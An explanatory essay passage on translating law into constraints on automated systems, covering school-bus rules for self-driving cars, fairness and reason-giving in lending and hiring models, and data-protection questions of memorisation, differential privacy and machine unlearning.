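- s: the bus is standing with its red signals on.
- p: the car is passing the bus.
- e: the car's encounter with the bus begins, meaning that the car is approaching and s has just become true or the bus has just come within range.
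- h: the car is standing still in front of the bus.
- r: the car is free to go on.

The symbol G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". A first attempt might be

G(s ⇒ ¬p)

The formula requires that, at every moment when the bus's signals are on, the car is not passing it. This forbids the main danger but does not require the car to stop, so a car could crawl towards waiting children as long as it did not draw level with the bus. A car also violates the formula if the signals come on when it is already halfway past, although no driver could have avoided that.

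The Texas statute, section 545.066 of the state's Transportation Code, is more precise. A driver who approaches the bus must stop before reaching it and may not proceed until the bus moves off, the bus driver signals to go ahead, or the signals go off. Any of these three events makes r true. The duty to stop then becomes

G(e ⇒ (¬p U (h ∨ r)))

where X U Y means that X holds until Y happens, and that Y does happen. From the start of the encounter, the car does not pass until it has halted or is free to go on. The duty to stay needs a second formula:

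G((h ∧ s) ⇒ (h W r))

Here W is a weaker "until", which also allows for Y never happening. If the bus breaks down with its signals on, a car that waits indefinitely complies with the formula. If the formula used U instead, the car would violate it however long it waited.

Writing the two duties as separate formulas makes it possible to identify which one a car violated. The cars in Waymo's recall that stopped and then drove on satisfied the first formula but violated the second.

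The formulas still need correcting. The bus driver's wave may end before the car starts to move, and because the second formula applies at every moment, the car would then need another wave. So r must stay true from the driver's wave until the car has passed the bus. A car at the back of a queue also violates the second formula if it stops and then moves forward a few metres to close the gap, which the legislature presumably did not mean to forbid.

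Filling other gaps requires numbers that the statute does not contain. The Austin street has a speed limit of 35 mph, or 15.6 m/s. With half a second to react and braking of 6 m/s², a car needs about 28 metres to stop. If the red signals come on when the car is 20 metres away, no action satisfies the first formula. The engineer therefore has to restrict e to cases in which the car can still stop, and has to choose the hardest braking to assume when judging whether it can. That choice, which legislators did not make, determines whether some cars stop or pass.

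Even perfect formulas fail when their input is wrong, as safety filters do. The agent's "No" in January was a wrong input, and a detector that makes errors like those in ROAD-R could produce another with no human involved.

### Exceptions and officers

Texas exempts drivers on a separate roadway, such as the far side of a divided highway. An engineer can add this exemption by replacing e with e ∧ ¬d, where d means the bus is on a separate roadway, and by restricting the second formula in the same way. An exception for a police officer who waves the car through requires another condition, ¬o, and an exception for a fire engine that needs the space may require one more. The formula grows with each exception, and nobody can be sure the list is complete.

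Lists of exceptions also cause a problem in ordinary logic, because the duty to stop follows only if the program has established that every exception is absent. If a van hides the junction and the program cannot tell whether an officer is waving the car through, it can derive neither a duty to stop nor permission to go. Defeasible logic, which researchers in law and computing have long used, applies a rule unless the program establishes that an exception holds. The car then stops by default and drives on only when it has identified the officer's signal. Somebody still has to choose the default for each rule, and the cautious choice is less obvious on a freeway, where an unnecessary stop is dangerous.

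*On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law* (Prakken, 2017) examines how far Dutch traffic law contains the features that make statutes hard to automate, such as exceptions, conflicts between rules, vague terms, changes in the law and the need for common-sense knowledge. Some of the conflicts have a clear solution. Under Dutch law, traffic signs prevail over general rules, and an officer's directions prevail over both. A program can easily represent this order.

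Recognising the direction is much harder. The program has to identify a person as an officer, work out whether a gesture is meant for this car or the one beside it, and decide which rule the gesture suspends. Construction workers and school crossing guards also direct traffic, and after a crash so do passers-by with no authority. The police on Interstate 280 gave their instruction by the way they moved their cars, which a list of known signals would probably not include.

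### "Due care" as a number

Prakken's study also deals with vague terms. Dutch law forbids any behaviour on the road that causes or could cause danger. Taken literally, this would ban all driving, since any moving car could cause danger. Judges apply the rule sensibly because they know what people normally expect of a careful driver.

American regulators use similar language. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. The child suffered minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Blad reports that Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that according to its own model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

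That comparison concerns the braking. "Appropriate caution" may also concern the speed beforehand, and here an engineer can at least make the question precise. If a child could appear at a distance of D metres, a car with reaction time ρ and braking b can stop in time only if its speed v satisfies

v·ρ + v² / 2b ≤ D

With ρ = 0.5 s and b = 8 m/s², a car can drive at up to 8 m/s (about 18 mph) if D is 8 metres, and up to 4 m/s (about 9 mph) if D is 3 metres.

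Choosing the values in the formula is harder than writing it. Somebody has to decide how close to a parked car a child might appear, and how likely that must be before the self-driving car has to slow down. Applying the rule to every parked car would slow traffic too much, but applying it only near a school at drop-off time requires the school's timetable. A company can choose values, test the resulting behaviour and document its reasons, but it can't know in advance that a court will agree. For vague terms, a formal constraint is therefore a proposal about what the law requires. It is still useful because a regulator can criticise a written value of 3 metres more easily than a tendency somewhere in a neural network.

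### Rulebooks

Rules can conflict even when each is clear. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposed ranking them. Each rule gives every possible path of the car a score, which is zero if the path obeys the rule and rises with the severity of the violation. A rulebook is a set of such rules with a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Path A is at least as good as path B if, for every rule on which A scores worse, A scores better on some higher-ranked rule.

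Waymo's recall is a good example. One rule requires the car to remain stopped for a school bus, and driving on scores 1. The other prohibits obstructing priority vehicles and is scored in seconds of obstruction. If the software estimates that waiting will obstruct a bus for 20 seconds, waiting scores 20 under the second rule, compared with 1 for driving on under the first.

| Path | Remain stopped for the bus | Do not obstruct | Weighted sum (10 and 1) |
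|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Drive on | 1 | 0 | 10 |

If the developers add up the scores with weights of 10 and 1, driving on has the lower total, so the car drives on. With a larger weight on the school bus rule, the same thing would happen once the software predicted a long enough obstruction. If the rulebook instead ranks the school bus rule higher, the car waits whether the obstruction lasts 20 seconds or 20 minutes. Waymo's description of its fix amounts to such a ranking, though the company has not published how its software represents it.

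A strict ranking of rules also causes problems. If "stay in your lane" ranks above "avoid harsh braking", the car must brake hard to avoid crossing the line by a centimetre. Designers can reduce this problem by scoring tiny violations as zero, but they must then choose the thresholds. Leaving two rules unranked is more honest than inventing a ranking, but the car must still choose a path when those rules conflict.

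Tests of learned planners have begun to treat traffic rules differently from comfort and progress. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) uses a score in which running a red light multiplies the result by zero, so a planner that would otherwise score 0.9 for progress and comfort scores zero. However, the score waives a penalty wherever the recorded human driver would have incurred it too. This avoids penalizing a planner for crossing a line to get around an obstacle, but it also leaves ordinary human violations unpenalized. A high score therefore shows only that a planner follows the law about as well as the recorded drivers, who sometimes broke it.

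### Should a car ever break a traffic rule?

Much driving that appears to break the law is legal. Many traffic codes let drivers cross a centre line to pass an obstruction when the way is clear, and an officer can wave a car through a red light. A car whose designers left out these exceptions would get stuck behind a broken-down lorry that it could legally pass. Designers can fix this by formalising the law more completely, without permitting the car to violate it.

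Speeding is the more serious dispute. Waymo's cars keep to posted freeway limits, though that could change, according to FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*. One early passenger, whose car never exceeded 65 mph, graded the ride B-plus and wished it had gone faster. Over 20 miles, driving at 75 mph instead of 65 saves only about two and a half minutes and gives the car a third more kinetic energy to lose in a crash. People who favour matching surrounding traffic point out that a slow car forces others to brake or change lanes, but a slow car can use the right-hand lane, as the passenger's car mostly did.

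A company's decision to break a rule also has wider effects than a driver's, because its software repeats the violation in thousands of cars every day. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because an optional setting let them roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla had limited this to junctions where the software detected no other traffic, so the risk at each stop was probably small, but NHTSA did not accept a deliberate violation as a product feature. If a rule is too strict for automated cars, a company can ask the legislature to change it.

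In an emergency, a car should cross a solid line if that is the only way to avoid a pedestrian, and most courts would probably excuse a human driver who did the same. A rulebook can allow this by ranking the pedestrian's safety above the rule against crossing the line. However, the software may too often classify ordinary situations as emergencies. Waymo's cars passed school buses because the software wrongly identified a reason to move. Any permission to override a rule therefore needs strict conditions, and somebody needs to review a record of each use.

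### Who answers for a violation

With Tesla's system, the person in the driver's seat must supervise and is normally responsible for traffic offences. A Waymo taxi has nobody in that seat. California's traffic law was long unclear about whom the police should cite in that case, but new rules let them cite the company that owns the car, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can electronically order cars to leave or avoid an area, and the order takes effect within two minutes. During a fire or a police operation, this means the car does not have to interpret an officer's gestures.

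The remote agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer, which makes it harder to assign blame. Under the definition the NTSB cites, remote assistance is information or advice, so the automated system was still driving when it acted on that answer. Waymo chose the system, the wording of the question and the staff training, which is a good reason to hold the company responsible rather than the agent. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

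A traffic fine means little to a company of Waymo's size, and no federal agency approves driving systems in advance. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that manufacturers certify their own vehicles and that the agency investigates possible defects afterwards. A state permit gives regulators more power. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the state's order requires Waymo to demonstrate that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they may return to freeways.

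The published conditions include no figure for how reliable the cars must be. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating a rate of at most one incursion per 1,000 work zones would take about 3,000 encounters without an incursion, all with the same software. Each substantial update would weaken that evidence, because changing one component can make the cars break a rule they had appeared to follow, as happened with the August 2025 release.

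## Laws on decisions about individuals

Whether a loan refusal was lawful depends on the lender's grounds, on how comparable applicants fared and sometimes on who made the decision. The refusal letter alone is therefore not enough to identify a violation, whereas a recording usually shows whether a car passed a stopped school bus.

Laws on lending, hiring, dismissal, insurance and public benefits impose three kinds of requirements. The outcome must not discriminate unlawfully, for instance by sex or race. The person affected may have a right to reasons, as refused borrowers do in the United States. A human may have to make or review the decision. A lender whose model treats everyone alike still breaks the law if it cannot tell refused applicants why they were refused. An employer may also break the law by dismissing people without the required human review, even if its software is right in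 every case.

### What past decisions teach a model

A model fitted to loan officers' decisions learns their prejudices, just as one fitted to biased hiring records does. Lenders can avoid this by training on repayment instead of approval, but they only have repayment records for people who received a loan. Suppose a bank accepted 900 of 1,000 applicants from one district and 100 of 1,000 from another, where its officers demanded exceptional finances. The bank would have almost no repayment records for ordinary applicants from the second district, so the model may overestimate or underestimate their risk. The bank could collect the missing records by granting some loans at random to people it would normally refuse, although this costs money.

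Sometimes a model uses the protected characteristic as an input. The Dutch tax administration used a model to select childcare benefit claims for checks, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2021 the country's data protection authority fined the administration €2.75 million for discriminatory use of nationality data.

Language models draw on patterns learned from text that no lender or employer chose. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) gave several models real mortgage applications in which they had varied the applicant's race and credit score. Black applicants needed a score about 120 points higher than white applicants for the same approval rate. Instructing the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest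 rates. Such an instruction is easy to add but, like a penalty in training, does not guarantee unbiased decisions.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that rank résumés by how well they match a job description. They used over 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations and changed only the names. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests, and female-associated names in only 11%. These percentages show how often there was a significant difference, not how large it was. Both audits used models that are now more than two years old, so they are poor evidence of how often current models discriminate, but better evidence that an employer or lender should run such a test before using a model.

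### Leaving out sex or race

Removing sex from a model's inputs is a hard constraint because two applicants who differ only in their recorded sex then always get the same score. This does much to meet a ban on treating people differently because of their sex, but other inputs can act as proxies for sex. For example, if most part-time workers among the applicants are women, a deduction for part-time work mostly affects women.

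A neutral practice that harms one protected group more than others can create liability for disparate impact, even if nobody intended the effect. Whether American lending law recognises this liability is now in dispute. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through rules called Regulation B. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a final rule of 22 April 2026 removed the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, and added a statement that ECOA does not recognise such liability.

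The rule keeps an exception for proxies, which are neutral criteria that stand in for a protected characteristic. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* quotes the exception as covering proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". A learned model has no such intention, so if it learns that postcodes predict default and thereby sorts applicants largely by race, Regulation B no longer seems to forbid this unless a person chose or kept the postcodes for that purpose. The same model may still be illegal under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, where disparate-impact liability remains in force, according to Mondaq.

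The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Four organisations had sued in Washington in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments continue until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. Two other organisations filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to an announcement for the plaintiffs' lawyers (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The rule was still in effect in November, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026).

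Lenders who want to limit the effects anyway can add a fairness constraint, such as a maximum difference of five percentage points between the approval rates of men and women. Separate score cutoffs for men and women could meet this limit exactly, but they treat applicants differently because of their sex, which ECOA forbids. A common alternative is to train many models of similar accuracy and choose the one with the smallest gap in approval rates. SolasAI, one of the plaintiffs in Washington, develops software that detects and reduces bias in credit models, so it also has a commercial interest in the old rule.

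A developer also needs to know applicants' sex or race to measure the gap. In July 2026, the EU widened the legal basis for using such sensitive data to detect and correct bias. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), developers may use it only where strictly necessary, must first consider non-sensitive or artificial data, and have no new duty to look for bias. In the United States, a separate CFPB rule of May 2026 removed prices and reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small business loans, which will make disparities harder for outsiders to find.

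### When fairness measures conflict

Even a lender that wants to treat two groups fairly has to choose a measure of fairness. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and an applicant is "qualified" if they would repay the loan. The qualified share is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups, the model accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
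|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and accepted | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 50 | 80 |
| Share of all applicants accepted | 45% | 24% |
| Share of accepted applicants who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

A qualified applicant has the same chance in either group, and so does an unqualified one. But an acceptance means less in group B, where a third of the accepted applicants will not repay. The reason is visible in a short formula. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, t the acceptance rate among the qualified, u the rate among the unqualified, and q the share of accepted applicants who are qualified. Then

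q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × t / u

For group A this gives 1 × 8 = 8, so q is 8/9. For group B it gives 0.25 × 8 = 2, so q is 2/3. If t and u are the same in both groups and p differs, q has to differ.

Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* that t, u and q cannot all be equal across two groups if the groups have different shares of qualified people and the model accepts some qualified and some unqualified people in each. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar theorem for probability scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. A lender might want a score of 70% to mean a 70% chance of repaying in both groups, and might also want the average score to be the same in both groups among people who repay and among people who default. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal shares of people who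 repay or the model predicts every case perfectly.

The lender can equalise q by being stricter with group B. To raise q to 89% for group B while still accepting 80% of its qualified members, the model can accept only 2.5% of the unqualified ones. An unqualified applicant from group A is then four times as likely to be accepted as one from group B. Equalising acceptance rates is even harder, because accepting 45% of group B means accepting 450 people, of whom at most 200 are qualified.

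A better model reduces the conflict but does not remove it. If the model accepted only 1% of the unqualified in both groups, q would be 99% in group A and 95% in group B. Both theorems also assume that the label "qualified" is correct. In hiring, the label may be a former manager's rating, and unfair ratings could account for part of the difference between 50% and 20%. A model can then satisfy any of these measures when they are calculated from those ratings and still be unfair to the people managers underrated.

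Statutes seldom specify how to measure discrimination. Legislators wrote most of them for human decisions, which courts judge case by case on intentions, justifications and whether a less harmful practice was available. Choosing a measure also means choosing who bears the errors, and a general ban on discrimination lets a legislature avoid that choice. ECOA does not even settle whether effects count. The plaintiffs read its ban on discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics as covering effects, while the CFPB finds no effects-based language in the text.

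American law comes closest to a numerical standard in hiring, where federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978. The rule treats a group's selection rate as a sign of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. In the example, 24% is just over half of 45%, so an employer with these figures would have had to explain the difference, even though the model treats equally qualified people alike.

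### Scores that move in one direction

A model can treat a person unfairly for reasons unrelated to any group she belongs to. Suppose 80 of 100 past borrowers with three missed payments repaid their loans, as did 21 of 25 with four. A flexible model may learn that the probability of repayment rises from 80% to 84% with the fourth missed payment, although the difference could easily be due to chance. An applicant with three missed payments could then improve her score by missing another.

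A monotonic model rules this out. For an input j such as missed payments, a score f may only fall (or stay the same) as the input rises if

x′ⱼ ≥ xⱼ, and x′ₖ = xₖ for every other input k ⇒ f(x′) ≤ f(x)

Here x and x′ are two applicants who are alike in everything else. For an input such as income, the last inequality sign is reversed. Like the rule in the diabetes study, this condition compares two outputs, so a single score cannot satisfy or violate it.

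In this example, the nearest estimates that obey the rule combine the two groups, which gives both a repayment rate of 101/125, or 80.8%. Developers can build the same rule into larger models. In a model made of decision trees, the training program rejects any split that would give the side with more missed payments a higher score, and limits later splits so that they can't undo the order. A neural network is monotonic in an input if every path from that input to the score has the right sign. Both methods impose hard constraints, so the rule holds even for applicants unlike any in the records.

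Monotonicity is mostly good practice and not a legal duty, but Regulation B contains a close relative. A lender may use age in a statistically sound scoring system as long as an applicant of 62 or over does no worse on account of age than the most favoured younger group. With the other inputs x held fixed, that requires

f(x, a) ≥ f(x, b) for every age a ≥ 62 and every age b < 62

The law allows a credit score to rise or fall with age for applicants under 62. This is one of the few legal rules on lending that an engineer can copy into a model almost word for word.

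Imposing a direction on every input would be a mistake. People who use none of their available credit may be riskier than those who use a little, for example because they have no recent record of repayment. A rule that more use always lowers the score would wrongly give them the higher score.

### Reasons for a refusal

An American lender that refuses an application must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The lender cannot just point to a credit report or to the factors that lowered the applicant's general credit score. More than four reasons are unlikely to help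 the applicant.

Lenders usually meet this duty with reason codes, a fixed list of statements linked to the model's inputs. The comment accepts two ways of choosing them when a scoring system refuses somebody. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other with the average among all applicants. Suppose that the pass mark is 58:

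| Factor | Refused applicant | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 15 | 25 | 29 |
| Debt relative to income | 15 | 22 | 35 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 78 |

Under the first method, late payments are the main reason, with a shortfall of 10 points against 7 for debt. Under the second, debt is the main reason, with a shortfall of 20 points against 14 for late payments. A notice based on either method would be lawful. The applicant learns what counted against her, but not necessarily what change would most easily get her approved.

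Both methods assume that every factor has points of its own, which is often untrue of learned models. Suppose a model gives every applicant a score of 70, except those with both high debt and a new job, who get 40. Removing either factor restores all 30 points, so each seems responsible for the whole loss. Shapley values, a common way of dividing such effects, average each factor's effect over the orders in which the factors could have been added, which assigns a loss of 15 points to each. This is a reasonable convention for dividing the loss, but still a convention. A lender could instead use a model whose score is a sum of separate terms, one for each factor, and read the reasons directly from it.

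Monotonic models also make notices to applicants easier to interpret. According to the CFPB, a notice may cite "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. If the model's score can rise with length of residence over some ranges and fall over others, the applicant cannot tell from the notice whether staying or moving would raise the score.

The reasons given for a decision have to come from the calculation that produced it, and more training does not ensure that they do. A language model trained on thousands of refusal letters could write a convincing letter that cites debt when the decision was based on the applicant's postcode, and that letter would break the rule.

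The CFPB issued a circular in 2022 on giving reasons for credit refusals made by complex algorithms, and a second in 2023 that added to it. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The duty to give reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B, so the withdrawal did not end it.

### A person who decides

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". From 1 July 2027 it forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when deciding to discipline or dismiss someone. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains that an employer who relies "primarily" on the system's output must have a human corroborate the decision from the underlying data or from other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, the employer may not use the output. The statute does not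 define "primarily".

Employees dismissed in this way must receive a written notice, and they can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. The penalty is $500 per violation, on top of other remedies, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). SB 947 does not cover hiring. A broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

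Training cannot satisfy this requirement, because it concerns whether a person corroborated the decision rather than what the model outputs. Even if a model always agreed with a careful human reviewer, its decision to dismiss someone would be unlawful unless a person had corroborated it. The system around the model therefore has to ensure compliance, for instance through personnel software that does not issue a dismissal until a named person has recorded the evidence for it.

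A good review catches errors that cannot be detected from the model's data alone. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that uses timecards to flag an employee as chronically absent. Her personnel file shows that she is on protected leave, so the employer cannot lawfully act on the flag.

Reviewers may also just agree with the recommendation. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. A manager who may have to defend a dismissal in court might check more carefully than a participant in an experiment. Still, an employer would do well to have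 reviewers examine the evidence before seeing the recommendation, and to slip in some cases with known errors to find out how many they catch.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender draws strongly on the score, so the right still applies when a bank employee merely passes the score on.

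The EU's AI Act adds duties, including human oversight, for systems it classes as high-risk. The list (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes systems used in recruitment and dismissal, and those that assess creditworthiness, eligibility for essential public benefits, or risks and prices in life and health insurance. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, the date is 2 August 2028.

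### A rule that changes after training

Suppose that in 2025 a lender had two models of nearly equal accuracy. The slightly more accurate one approved 60% of men and 45% of women, and the other approved 58% and 54%. The lender chose the second because the effects test was in force. Regulation B has not included that test since July 2026, so the lender may switch to the first. If a court restores the test in 2027, the lender will have to switch back. ECOA protects lenders who relied in good faith on an official rule that a court later strikes down, but this protection covers only decisions already made and is no defence under state law.

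To add or remove the effects test, a lender has to switch to the model it rejected earlier or train a new one, because it can't simply edit the trained model. It also has to repeat its tests of accuracy, disparities and reason codes. A lender that has kept the rejected model and its test results can make the change much faster.

The April rule affects some models more directly. For-profit lenders may no longer use race or sex as a condition of eligibility in special programmes for disadvantaged groups, as they could before. A model that took such a characteristic as an input may no longer use it.

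Blanking out the input does not properly repair a model, as an example from insurance shows. Since December 2012, after a ruling by the Court of Justice, insurers in the EU may not charge men and women different premiums on new contracts. A model might previously have set car premiums at €500, plus €200 for men. If the insurer deletes the €200, everyone pays €500, but with equal numbers of men and women the average cost is still €600, so the insurer loses €100 per policy. Retraining the model without sex as an input raises the basic premium to €600. It may also raise the premium for powerful engines if more men drive them, which partly restores the difference between men and women through a proxy.

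In the EU, retraining can also bring an entire older credit model under the AI Act's high-risk duties. Orrick explains that credit models on the market before 2 December 2027 come under these duties only if their providers substantially modify them afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A provider that finds a fault in an older model in 2028 may therefore have a reason to leave it unrepaired, because a thorough repair could count as a substantial modification.

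## Laws on what a model may store or produce

Discrimination law concerns how a model's decisions affect people, so an outsider can look for violations by submitting varied applications and comparing the decisions. Privacy and copyright law can also apply to what a model's parameters contain and to how its developer obtained the training data. A developer can therefore break these laws even if all the model's outputs are correct and harmless.

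In 2021 Everalbum, an American photo storage company, settled with the Federal Trade Commission, which had accused it of using customers' photos for face recognition without proper consent. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the models it had built from those photos, regardless of how well they recognised faces.

### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets people require a company to erase personal data about them "without undue delay" on any of six grounds. These include that the company no longer needs the data, that the person has withdrawn consent and that the company processed the data unlawfully. Exceptions include freedom of expression, legal claims and research that the erasure would seriously impair.

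Article 17 of the GDPR doesn't mention learned models. Deleting a row from a database is easy, but the company may also have trained a model on that row. The difficulty of removing the row's influence from the model does not clearly excuse the company from doing so. Article 17 lets a company that has published the data consider cost and available technology when telling others about the erasure request, but it makes no similar allowance for the duty to erase.

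Whether the duty extends to the model depends on whether the model still contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that language models store none, so that people's rights concern only what goes in and what comes out. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, did not accept this as a general rule. Under EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

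- that somebody could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model
- that somebody could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not

The assessment must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. National authorities decide case by case, and the EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant".

If a developer had no right to use the data it trained a model on, the consequences depend on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does and the developer uses the model itself, authorities must assess how far the original breach affects that use. If another company uses it, they should consider whether that company properly checked where the data came from. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and in the EDPB's view the original breach should not affect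 its later operation. Everalbum would have had a better chance of keeping its models under this approach, provided it could show that they were anonymous.

### Memorisation

A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce it because the passage was in the training data. The usual test comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022). The tester prompts the model with the beginning of a training document, has it continue by choosing the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) at each step, and checks whether the continuation matches the original. Carlini and colleagues found more memorisation when the model was larger, when the passage occurred more often in the training data, and when the prompt was longer. A test with short prompts can therefore miss memorised passages that the model would reproduce from a longer prompt.

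A model may also reproduce a passage only some of the time. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a tester can calculate the chance of a whole passage by multiplying:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, it reproduces the passage 61% of the time. At 0.9 per token the chance is 0.5%, but someone who tries 1,000 times has a 99% chance of getting the passage at least once. The number of queries an attacker can make therefore matters for the EDPB's test.

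*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of calculation. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing a 50-token excerpt. The larger models in the study had not memorised most of the other books. An average over the whole training set would therefore be a poor guide to how much of a particular author's work a model has memorised, or whether it has memorised a particular person's address.

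A match between a model's output and a training document isn't always evidence of memorisation. Any competent model can continue "Monday, Tuesday" correctly without having seen a particular calendar. For short or predictable passages, a tester needs to compare the model with one trained without the document.

### Differential privacy

Developers can limit memorisation during training instead of looking for it afterwards. Let D be a training set, D′ the same set with one record added or removed, and M a training procedure that involves some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

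Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Including one particular record in the data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, plus a tiny allowance δ. Suppose ε is 2, so e^ε is about 7.4, and someone tests whether patients' records were in the training data. If the test wrongly identifies 1% of patients whose records were not used, it can correctly identify at most about 7.4% of those whose records were used.

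The usual method limits how far any one record can move the parameters at each training step and then adds random noise. This lowers the model's quality. Google's VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model released in September 2025, has a guarantee of ε ≤ 2, and Google detected no memorisation in it. By Google's own comparison, it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

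In VaultGemma, a "record" is a stretch of 1,024 tokens, not a person. A person whose details appear in several stretches gets weaker protection, because the ε values add up. In the example with a false alarm rate of 1%, two stretches raise the limit from 7.4% to about 55%. With three, e⁶ is about 403, so the formula gives a limit above 100%, which rules nothing out.

Differential privacy also doesn't by itself make a model comply with data protection law. The GDPR sets no value of ε below which a model counts as anonymous. The guarantee concerns the trained model, so it doesn't make the collection of the data lawful or delete the copy in the company's database. It also doesn't prevent a model from revealing something about a person that follows from other people's data. If a model learns from thousands of patients that a certain drug is almost always prescribed for epilepsy, it can infer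 the illness of anyone who takes the drug, whether or not that person's record was in the data. A small ε for each person would still be good evidence for the EDPB's test, because the guarantee also covers attacks not yet devised.

### Machine unlearning

Most existing models were trained without such a guarantee, and retraining a large one for every erasure request would be far too expensive. Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular data from a model without retraining it in full. Ideally, the resulting model is indistinguishable from one that was never trained on the data.

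*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) shows how to remove a record's influence exactly if the developer prepares for it before training. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. With 20 parts, erasing one record means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data. The saving disappears when requests accumulate, because with 100 requests spread at random, each model has only a 0.6% chance of needing no retraining. Each model also trains on less data, which can reduce accuracy.

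For large language models, researchers mostly use approximate methods, which train the finished model a little further so that it stops giving the unwanted information. When asked directly, the model often seems to have lost it, but tests published in 2025 suggest that much of the information usually remains in the model.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined how rounding a model's parameters, which developers routinely do to save memory, affects unlearning. After unlearning with methods designed to preserve general ability, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After rounding to four bits per parameter, they retained 83%. This is probably because unlearning changes each parameter only slightly, so rounding can erase the change. For example, if unlearning moves a parameter from 0.52 to 0.51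 and rounding allows only steps of 0.1, both values become 0.5.

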